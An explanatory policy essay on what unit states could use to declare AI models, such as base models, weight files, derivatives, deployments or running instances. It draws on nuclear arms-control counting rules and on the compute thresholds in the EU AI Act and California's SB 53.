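# What states could count when they declare AI models: base models, weight files, derivatives, deployments and running instances

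## Declarations between states, and why an AI model can be copied for almost nothing

In arms control, a declaration is a statement by one state to others of what it holds or does. A government might report how many missile launchers it has, which of its laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, or how many troops will join next month's exercise. Other governments can compare the report with their own intelligence and ask about any differences. The states must first agree on a unit of account, the kind of thing that a declaration lists and counts as one. This is fairly easy for launchers, though even nuclear negotiators have needed special conventions, such as counting each bomber as one warhead. Choosing a unit for AI is hard because a model is a large body of numbers that its owner can duplicate in minutes, alter cheaply and run in thousands of places at once.

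### Giving information and accepting a limit

A declaration does not by itself limit what a state may do. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange reports on their research laboratories, vaccine factories and outbreaks of infectious disease, but the reports do not commit them to any numerical limit on these. The Vienna Document of 1999, an agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, does set limits. It caps how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold in three years, and how many with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks it may hold in one year. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, classes the biological reports as transparency measures and the Vienna caps as constraint measures. States have accepted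 constraints less often in worldwide forums than in bilateral or regional deals.

A numerical commitment is a promise that a declared count will stay at, below or above a stated number. It depends much more than a report does on a clear definition of the unit being counted. Disagreement about what counts as a laboratory makes two governments' reports harder to compare, but disagreement about what counts as an exercise lets a government get around a cap by holding an extra exercise and calling it something else.

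Few members of the Biological Weapons Convention file their reporting forms consistently. Puscas attributes this mainly to unwillingness and, to a lesser extent, to a shortage of trained staff. Some forms contain errors because officials ran out of time or two agencies failed to coordinate. The forms also risk falling behind the science. An honest mistake can raise the doubts that the exchange of forms was meant to settle. This is one reason to choose a unit for counting AI models that rushed officials in different ministries would apply in the same way.

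Both the biological reports and the Vienna caps are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that rival states take to reduce uncertainty about each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities. Many such measures don't require states to count anything, so two states can set up a hotline without agreeing on what a warhead is.

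At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, some delegates worried that further measures could stall because AI has no clear definition and is not a single technology. Others answered that states had agreed on measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. That argument works for measures such as talks and warnings, but not for an inventory, because states cannot report a number without knowing what to count.

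### Talks and proposals, but no inventories

The United States and China have so far kept to talks and warnings. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes his aim of moving "from opaque to more transparency". Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' sentences side by side. They nearly match, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

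In November, before a further summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

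None of these commitments obliges either state to list what it holds. They also lack enforcement or verification, and they would not slow AI development in either country. For these reasons, Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers them confidence-building measures, not arms control. Before the first round of talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to seek agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The text the two governments published after the September summit contains no such definition.

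Proposals from outside government have avoided counting too. In 2023 the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The list that came out of it, which Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) set out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, runs as follows:

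- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- model cards, system cards and transparency reports, which document what a model can do, where it fails and how it did in testing
- watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-made content
- joint red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

None of these involves counting models. The same is true of UNIDIR's own list of ideas for states, which includes national AI strategies, common safety definitions, talks between militaries about doctrine and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

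The system card is the closest thing to an inventory entry, since a developer writes one for a particular model or system. But Shoker and colleagues, who use "foundation model" for both base models and the fine-tuned versions made from them, observe that cards often describe the base model, while the public gets a version with further training. An outsider who tests the public version is therefore testing a different model from the one on the card. This gap matters more between rival states, because a state may have reasons to overstate or understate what its base models can do.

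### How developers train, store and run a model

A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Together they determine what the model does. Training a language model starts with random weights. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the real one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this across trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which engineers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations).

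During the training run, engineers save the weights at intervals, partly so that a crash does not erase all their progress. Each saved set is a checkpoint. The model with the final weights from this large run is a base model, and it remains one whatever anybody later builds from it.

Weights are stored on disk as ordinary data. A weight file is a particular stored set of weights, even if the storage system splits it into many pieces, and a copy is a bit-for-bit duplicate. Anyone who has the file can also change it. A derivative is a model made from one or more others by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Fine-tuning briefly continues the training on a smaller body of material to give the model a specialty or style. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and compression stores each number less precisely to save space. In distillation, a developer trains a second,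 usually smaller model to imitate the first model's answers, so the result need not contain any of the original numbers.

To run a model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of one or more chips. One complete loaded set that answers requests is called a replica, and it can handle many conversations at the same time. In ordinary use, the weights do not change while the model answers. To add a second replica, the operator loads the same weight file onto more chips. Customers usually use a deployment, which is a product or service in which the developer has combined the model with instructions, filters, tools and a user interface.

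### What a copy costs

The Chinese company DeepSeek put DeepSeek-V3 online for anyone to download in December 2024. The model is no longer near the frontier, but it is still a useful case because DeepSeek published both its size and its training cost. It has 671 billion weights. Training took about 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or roughly 57 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

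DeepSeek stored most of the weights at one byte each, so the file is about 671 gigabytes, or 5,368 gigabits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

5,368 ÷ 10 ≈ 537 seconds,

or about nine minutes if the line runs at full speed. The training run lasted some 9,000 times as long. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 15 hours, and the whole file fits on a one-terabyte drive of the sort found in laptops.

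The gap between the cost of training and the cost of copying is wider for leading models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months over a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Copying time depends only on the size of the file and the speed of the line, so a model of the same size that cost ten times as much to train would still take nine minutes to copy.

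Running the copy requires holding all 671 gigabytes in chip memory, which takes at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory needed for conversations. So a state could store many duplicate weight files at little cost but have enough chips to run only a few of them.

### Kinds, copies and things that many can use at once

The question "how many?" can be ambiguous. A library with three copies of *Moby-Dick* has one novel or three books, depending on what is being counted. Philosophers call the novel a type and each copy a token. Similarly, a missile design is a type and each missile is a token. Arms controllers usually count the missiles, which makes sense because each additional missile takes metal, fuel and factory time, and adds to what its owner can destroy.

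An extra copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing and, until someone loads it onto chips, gives its owner little beyond a backup. Destroying a copy is an equally weak gesture if another exists somewhere. Counting distinct models instead of copies avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide how far fine-tuning or compression can change a model before it counts as a new one. There is no natural boundary between models comparable to the physical outline that separates one missile from another.

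Economists make a related distinction between rival and non-rival goods. A rival good serves one user at a time. For example, a launcher aboard one submarine cannot also be aboard another. A non-rival good, such as a formula or a recorded song, serves any number of users without running short. Weights are non-rival, but the chips that run them are rival because a chip running one job has less capacity for the next.

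The difference helps to explain why proposals for checking on AI often focus on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board contrasts computing power, which is physical and measurable, with data and algorithms, which are "easily copied and shared". Its list of things that states might verify includes the number of AI chips in use but not the number of models. Shoker and colleagues likewise attribute the emphasis on hardware to the fact that "software can easily proliferate and evade monitoring", though they doubt that hardware controls alone would prevent misuse. Chips are easier to count than models, but a rival could not tell from the total which models the chips are running, or whether the same model is also running somewhere else.

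### Five candidate units and one invented developer

A state that wanted to declare models themselves could choose among at least five units. It could count base models, with one entry for each large training run that produced one. It could count weight files, with one entry for each particular stored set of weights. It could count derivatives, which are models made by altering, merging, compressing or imitating other models. It could count deployments, which are the separate products, services or systems that use a model. Or it could count running instances, which may mean replicas, conversations or agents (models that work through a task over many steps with some independence).

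An invented developer illustrates the choice. Its holdings are given in round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Example holdings (invented) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1 |
| Saved weights of the base model | 20 checkpoints plus the final weights, all stored at 3 sites |
| Products | 2 |
| Fine-tunes made for customers | 400 |
| Small distilled model, released openly | 1, with 5,000 published derivatives |
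| Replicas running | 60 at night, 180 at peak |
| Conversations per replica | 500 |

Suppose the developer's government has to give a rival government a single number for how many AIs the developer has. An official who counts large training runs would report 1. An official who counts conversations would report 30,000 at night and 90,000 at the busiest hour of the next day, even though nobody has trained, altered or deleted anything in between.

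## What a unit must satisfy before its number means anything

A count is informative if it rises when its owner gets stronger and stays the same when nothing has changed. The conversation count in the invented example fails the second condition because it rises and falls with the time of day. American negotiators and their Soviet, later Russian, counterparts spent almost four decades looking for better units for counting nuclear forces. They never found a perfect one, and they learned most from the units that failed. Their agreements suggest six tests for any unit: it should be clearly identifiable, hard to add, observable, related to capability, and stable over time, and it should have no easy substitute that goes uncounted.

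In the treaties, a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. A missile carries one or more warheads, and its throw-weight is roughly the weight of the payload it can send towards its targets.

| Agreement | What counted as one | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | A launcher | No new fixed launchers on land; 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine tubes |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | A launcher or heavy bomber, sorted by type | 2,400 each, later 2,250, with lower limits for multiple-warhead types |
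| START I (1991) | A missile with its launcher; a bomber; an attributed warhead | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads and 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight each |
| New START (2010) | A deployed missile or bomber; a warhead; a launcher | 700 missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads and 800 launchers and bombers each |

### Launchers that satellites could see

SALT I stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building more fixed land-based launchers for long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The agreement also capped missile tubes on submarines, but it did not limit bombers or warheads.

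*The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a paper for the US Congress, explains that negotiators chose to count launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because each side could monitor the other's launchers. A satellite cannot show how many warheads a missile carries once the missile is in its silo. Counting them requires an on-site inspection, which Lowenthal thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse and the United States might too.

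Even satellite monitoring took some cooperation. In the text reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, each side promises not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other remote surveillance, and not to conceal things deliberately. The two countries also agreed that to get rid of a launcher, crews had to pull out the cables, cut off the power, blow up the silo and fill the hole with dirt. Launchers on trucks are much harder to track. The United States had wanted to ban them, but to finish the agreement it dropped the demand and left the question for later talks.

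A unit must be observable, which means the other state needs some way to confirm the units on a declared list, notice any that are missing from it, and check that scrapped units are gone.

### Three warheads on one launcher

SALT I did not stop either country from fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Specialists call these MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and it replaces single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones:

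100 launchers × 1 warhead = 100 warheads

100 launchers × 3 warheads = 300 warheads

The declared count is 100 both times. The state could even scrap half its launchers and report a 50 percent cut while its warheads rose from 100 to 150.

Equal counts also became less reassuring. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, one per silo, and assume in the attacker's favor that one warhead is enough to destroy a silo. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker would have to fire its whole force to destroy the other's silos. With three warheads per missile, it would need to fire only 34 missiles and would have 66 left. Henry Kissinger, who had helped shape SALT I as Nixon's national security adviser, argued in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay for TIME, that multiple warheads would favor whoever struck first, even if both sides had the same number of missiles and warheads. He thought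 this made the SALT approach obsolete.

A unit should track capability, so that a higher count usually means the owner can do more of what worries the other side. Whether it does depends on which ability is being measured. TIME's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* compares one American Minuteman III, which carries three accurate warheads totalling 600 kilotons, with Soviet missiles of 25 megatons each, three of which would be needed to hit the same targets. The Soviet side of this comparison is ahead by 3 to 1 in missiles and by 125 to 1 in explosive power (75,000 kilotons against 600), but the two sides are equal in targets hit.

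### What SALT I left out

Extra warheads were also cheap. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, later called them a "relatively low-cost" way to modernize that spared the country a "costly expansion" of its missile forces. Krepon (2016), who quotes Laird in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, credits multiple warheads with pushing the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000. A limit on launchers had left both governments free to spend money on warheads, which nobody was counting.

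The technology of the time only partly explains this. Satellites could count silos but not warheads, but Krepon argues that neither side could have relied on a new multiple-warhead missile without flight-testing it, and each could watch the other's tests from a distance. A high-level advisory committee told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a test ban without inspectors on the ground. In Krepon's account, hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapons, and the negotiators took care to avoid a ban. Kissinger's essay is more charitable. In it, the Soviet side ignored American hints about a ban, and Washington was reluctant to give up the one offensive program that Congress had funded. States may like a unit because of what it leaves out, and they could do the same with AI.

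Later treaties closed some of the gaps. Spare missiles, for example, can replace extra launchers if a crew can reload a silo quickly. SALT II prohibited rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The treaty also counted heavy bombers in the total. New START let either side raise the matter in a joint commission if it thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging.

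No treaty can list everything that might replace the things it counts, so the test is how much money and effort it takes to use an uncounted substitute. If getting around the limit takes about as much as breaking it, the limit still has some effect.

### Telling one missile from another

Before two states can count missiles with several warheads, they have to agree on which missiles those are. A similar problem had already arisen in SALT I, which barred states from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, even though the delegations could not agree on what a heavy missile was. The United States announced that it would treat any missile "significantly" larger than the largest existing light one as heavy, and hoped that the Soviet Union would take this into account.

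SALT II relied much more on definitions. Some Soviet missiles came in both single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions, and nobody could tell them apart once they were in silos. The negotiators adopted a counting rule nicknamed "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". If a state had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held. Every launcher for long-range missiles in two Soviet deployment areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted this way. The negotiators deliberately accepted errors about some launchers so that both governments would reach the same number from the same silos.

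The treaty also had to define when a modified missile became a new type, since it allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. A missile was new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. The 5 percent threshold was arbitrary, but it was useful because both sides had accepted it in advance and could measure the quantities involved.

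When a permitted object looked like one that a treaty limited, the owner sometimes had to change its appearance. The Soviet Union used 31 aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as tankers. SALT II gave it six months to alter them so that an observer could see that they could not serve as bombers.

The SS-20 and the SS-25 posed a harder version of this problem. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the SS-20. The SS-25 remained legal because its range was about 10,500 kilometers. Both missiles came from the same factory at Votkinsk, in canisters of similar size and weight, and their first stages looked alike. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the official inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the Soviet description of those stages as "outwardly similar, but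 not interchangeable", although popular accounts often say the two missiles shared a first stage. One of the few measurable differences was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

The United States worried that an SS-20 could leave the factory or sit at a base inside an SS-25 canister. The treaty let it keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk gates around the clock. They could weigh, measure and scan railcars big enough to hold a banned missile, and they could have a canister opened up to eight times a year.

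At the bases, the inspectors used the fact that the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts that a team went to one base of each kind in 1989 and recorded the neutrons coming through the canister walls. Later teams compared their readings with these benchmarks. If a reading differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviet hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

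Clear identity requires a rule that settles what counts as one unit and which units belong on the list. It also requires that someone be able to apply the rule to a real object whose owner may be trying to disguise it. The inspectors were able to apply their rule because a warhead emits neutrons whether or not its owner wants it to.

### How much one unit is worth, and for how long

SALT I's launcher counts meant less each year that the agreement was in force. The Historical Office of the US Secretary of Defense describes how the Soviet Union modernized within the limits, combining large throw-weight with better accuracy and multiple warheads. A silo that counted as one launcher in 1972 still counted as one several years later, though by then it might hold a far more dangerous missile.

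Counting warheads was the obvious repair, but it needed a convention for the warheads that nobody could see. One option was to credit every missile with the largest number it had ever carried in a test. Lowenthal worked out what this would have meant for the limits that President Reagan proposed in 1982, which allowed 5,000 warheads on missiles, of which no more than 2,500 could be on land. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles. They reportedly carried up to three warheads each, for a total of 1,650, but a test version had carried seven. Under the strict rule they would count as

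550 × 7 = 3,850 warheads,

which is well over the whole allowance for land-based missiles. A government in that position would have to scrap missiles it was entitled to keep. It would also have a reason to load the remaining ones to the maximum, since they would count as full anyway.

START I handled this by attribution. The two sides wrote an agreed number of warheads for each existing type into a shared database, and each deployed missile of that type counted for that number. As the text in Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* sets out, new types generally counted for the most warheads they had carried in tests. Many of them also had a minimum based on how much they could lift. Suppose that a new missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and that its lightest tested warhead weighs 300. The rule takes 40 percent of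 the throw-weight and divides it by the weight of the warhead:

0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 5.3

The missile counted as at least five warheads, even if its owner had tested it with three. This rule prevented a state from testing a large missile with few warheads and adding more later.

A separate limit capped each side's total throw-weight, a direct measure of its missiles' lifting power, at 3,600 tonnes, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. In 1982 Soviet land-based missiles had about 4,500 tonnes of throw-weight and American ones about 1,000, so the cap required a substantial Soviet cut. Throw-weight is harder to observe than a silo, because analysts have to follow a test flight from launch to reentry and calculate the figure from the signals the missile sends back to its engineers. The Soviet Union had sometimes encrypted those signals. The US State Department's *Protocol on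 ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* used the largest throw-weight a missile type had shown in tests and barred either side from raising an existing type's figure by more than 21 percent.

The treaty also restricted how a state could lower its count. A state could take warheads off some missiles and declare fewer, but if it removed more than two from each missile of a type, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, it had to do this after any reduction. Without this rule, a state could have put the old warheads back whenever it liked. A missile removed from its launcher for maintenance still counted until another replaced it.

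A unit should be stable over time in two ways. Routine operations should not change the total between declarations, and one unit should represent roughly the same amount of capability in five years as it does now. SALT I did well on the first requirement and badly on the second.

### A bomber that counts as one warhead

New START simplified the rule for missiles by counting the warheads actually on them, which inspectors could check at the bases. The two sides also gave individual weapons unique identifiers, in effect serial numbers, so inspectors could check a particular missile or bomber against the database. The treaty text in NTI's *New START Treaty* kept these identifiers confidential unless both sides agreed to release them.

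By contrast, the treaty counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. Under START I, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles had normally counted as ten warheads and its Soviet equivalent as eight. The count for 60 such American bombers would therefore have fallen from 600 warheads to 60 with no change to the aircraft.

Counting one weapon per bomber was a compromise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) reports that the United States wanted to count the actual weapons at bomber bases and Russia refused. Both countries normally kept these weapons in storage, so the rule overstated how many were on bombers on an ordinary day, but far understated the total if weapons stored nearby should be included. Critics noticed the undercount at once, and New Paradigms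 Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, because of the rule, the treaty might not require any cut in deployed warheads.

Counting each bomber as one warhead was still tolerable. Bombers take hours to arrive and their commanders can recall them, so they are a poor choice for a surprise attack. The error also had a limit. If a rival has 60 bombers that can carry up to ten weapons each, it declares 60 warheads but could have as many as 600, and a cautious planner can assume 600. To raise that maximum to 700, the rival must build ten more bombers, which takes years and a great deal of money, and satellites can detect them.

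In general, a crude proxy can work if new units are costly and visible. The treaties used expensive, visible stages of construction to decide when something began to count. Under START I, a new silo entered the total once workers had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's tubes entered when the submarine was launched, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. The test of costly addition matters because if extra bombers had been free, the total error, at up to nine warheads per bomber, would have had no upper limit.

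New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a shared limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026, gives a Russian account). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The treaty's counting rules are no longer in force, but they remain the most detailed attempt by rival states to agree on what counts as one weapon.

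### The tests applied to software

None of the tests mentions metal or concrete, so they carry over to AI with little change.

| Test | Question for a proposed unit of AI |
|---|---|
| Clear identity | Would officials in both states, working separately, agree on whether two items are one unit or two, and on whether they belong on the list? |
| Costly addition | Does one more unit take a lot of money, chips or time? |
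| Observability | Can the other state check declared units, and does it have a fair chance of finding undeclared ones, by means that both sides accept? |
| Relation to capability | Does a higher count usually mean that the owner can do more of what worries the other state? |
| Stability over time | Does the count stay put during routine operations, and will one unit still represent about as much next year? |
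| No cheap uncounted substitute | If the states capped the count, would it be expensive to get the same ability from something off the list? |

The requirement that adding a unit be costly is likely to be the hardest to meet for anything made of data, as it already was for cyber weapons. Nuclear weapons meet it more easily. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that inspectors concentrated on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because these materials are rare and radioactive. Baker finds a similar bottleneck for AI in the specialized chips used for large training runs, and argues that, with enough preparation, checking those chips need not be harder than nuclear inspection was. That is encouraging for units closely tied to large amounts of computing, but much less so for the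 others.

Observability is more contested. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behavior before it happens. A Help Net Security write-up of their paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, goes further, claiming that software leaves "nothing to weigh or count". This is too strong, since files have sizes and training runs draw power, and the same article proposes tracking computing resources because they leave a measurable footprint. Fujimoto and Benz's objection is stronger, but it is mainly about predicting what a model will do, which counting does not require. The inspectors at Votkinsk had to establish whether a missile was an SS-25, but they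 did not have to predict what the Soviet Union would do with it.

A unit can fail one of these tests and still be useful, as the bomber rule was despite failing the test of relation to capability. The seriousness of a failure depends on how much a government could gain from it and how soon its rival would notice. Failing more than one test is more dangerous. SALT I counted launchers, which were expensive and easy to see, but the count was a poor guide to the number of warheads, which were cheap to add.

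## The base model as the unit

If states count base models, each large training run gets one entry, so the hypothetical developer's 20 checkpoints, final weights and two products share a single entry.

Officials need two rules to draw up such a list. An identity rule determines whether two models count as the same model. A listing rule determines which models are large enough to include, since students and hobbyists train small ones every day. Lawmakers in Europe and California have already written versions of both rules, but for companies rather than states.

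### Where one model begins and ends

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers keep changing their models after release, so the European Commission had to decide how much change makes a new model. Under paragraph 23 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with the "large pre-training run", which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general abilities. The model remains the same one through all later work by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release.

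The Commission chose this broad reading because distillation, merging and quantisation (a form of compression) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A company might train a large model, distill it into a smaller one, merge that with an earlier version and compress the result, all within a few weeks. Any rule for which of these steps creates a new model would be hard to defend. The start of the large training run is at least an event that the company has to plan and pay for.

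The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its online answers to common questions still used the same rule in April 2026. The Commission says there that it treats every version from one provider's training run as one model "for now", because nobody has yet found a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't. A release with a new name may therefore legally be an old model. The Commission adds that telling whether it is may require technical details that companies do not publish.

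The rule also depends on who modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, further development by the original provider never produces a new model, while an outside company can become the provider of one if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That suits a law about companies' duties, but in a declaration between states it would let a government change its total by moving a model from one national laboratory to another. Two states could avoid this by treating all developers under one government's jurisdiction as a single developer.

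### Which models go on the list

Both laws use training compute to identify the most important models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be on a European list but not a Californian one.

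The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but it has practical advantages. It combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it before they start, because they have to reserve the chips. One method in the guidelines is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.79 million chip-hours, gives a rough example. Assume, as the Commission does in one of its own calculations, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent use:

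2.79 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about half the European threshold and a twentieth of the Californian one.

Under the guidelines, a provider that expects to cross 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training begins. It reports the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, and leave it off the list. Such errors affect only models close to the threshold, but a government that wanted to keep a model off the list would aim for that range.

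The Commission asks providers to include in the total nearly all computing that adds to the model's abilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It need not count safety testing, or failed experiments that taught its engineers something but did not add to the model's abilities.

SB 53 similarly counts later training. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's compute includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the Californian threshold during reinforcement learning,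 and a declaration that recorded only the main run would not show this.

California is vaguer than the EU about when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer must publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, though those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain how they decide. One training run could therefore lead to one report at one company and five at another. This does little harm when the reports are meant to inform the public, but two rival governments that counted them would be comparing their companies' reporting practices.

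### Runs that stop, continue, merge or stay secret

A training run that crashes and restarts should still count as one model. The Commission's rule treats an interrupted run as a single run, and would do so even after a six-month pause. The simplest rule for states would be to add a new entry only when a developer starts again from random weights.

That version is ambiguous when a developer builds its next model by continuing to train the last one. Suppose it trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and a year later continues from the final weights with fresh data and another 6 × 10^25 operations. The new model has had 2.5 times as much training as the old one and may be far more capable. Under paragraph 23, the two seem to be a single model because the same provider did the work. But the continuation could also be considered a large pre-training run that starts a new lifecycle.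 The wording allows both readings, so two foreign ministries could each choose the one that suited it.

European companies have money at stake in which reading applies. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a new version of such a model released today. A company can therefore gain by building on an old training run. A state under a limit on base models would have a stronger reason to do the same, since it could keep improving one model for years and still report only one base model.

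The states could, for example, close this gap by requiring a new entry whenever a model's total training compute has doubled since its last entry. The model in the example would get its second entry when its total reached 8 × 10^25. A government could not avoid this by splitting the training into small steps, because the total accumulates. The doubling threshold is as arbitrary as the 5 percent threshold that made a missile a new type under SALT II, but officials on both sides could apply it to the same training records.

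Merging causes a different problem, because it can create a large model without a large run. Take two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each. Neither is above the European threshold. Under the guidelines, the compute behind a merged model includes the training of the weights that went into it:

6 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The merged model is above the threshold, although merging took almost no computing. If both parents were fine-tuned from the same base model, adding their totals would count the shared training run twice, and an official who corrected for this would report a much lower figure than one who didn't. When both parents are already on the list, it makes more sense to record the merged model under their entries than to give it a separate one, since a government could otherwise add entries in an afternoon.

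Distillation by the original developer tends to hide compute. The guidelines exclude the compute that went into the parent model, though they include the work of generating private training text with it. Suppose a parent with 400 billion weights writes 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train a student with 8 billion weights. Generating text takes roughly 2 operations per weight per token, and training roughly 6, if every weight takes part in the calculation:

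generating the text: 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion = 1.6 × 10^24

training the student: 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1 × 10^23

The student's total is about 1.7 × 10^24, well below the European threshold, even if training the parent took a hundred times as much compute. It is also debatable whether the student is a separate model. The Commission lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, which suggests that the student belongs to its parent's lifecycle. But a student that starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens has had something very like a large training run of its own.

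For rival states, the most important case may be a finished model that its owner never releases. The AI Act covers models placed on the market. Internal use can count as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. But the Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further. It applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the public report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others.

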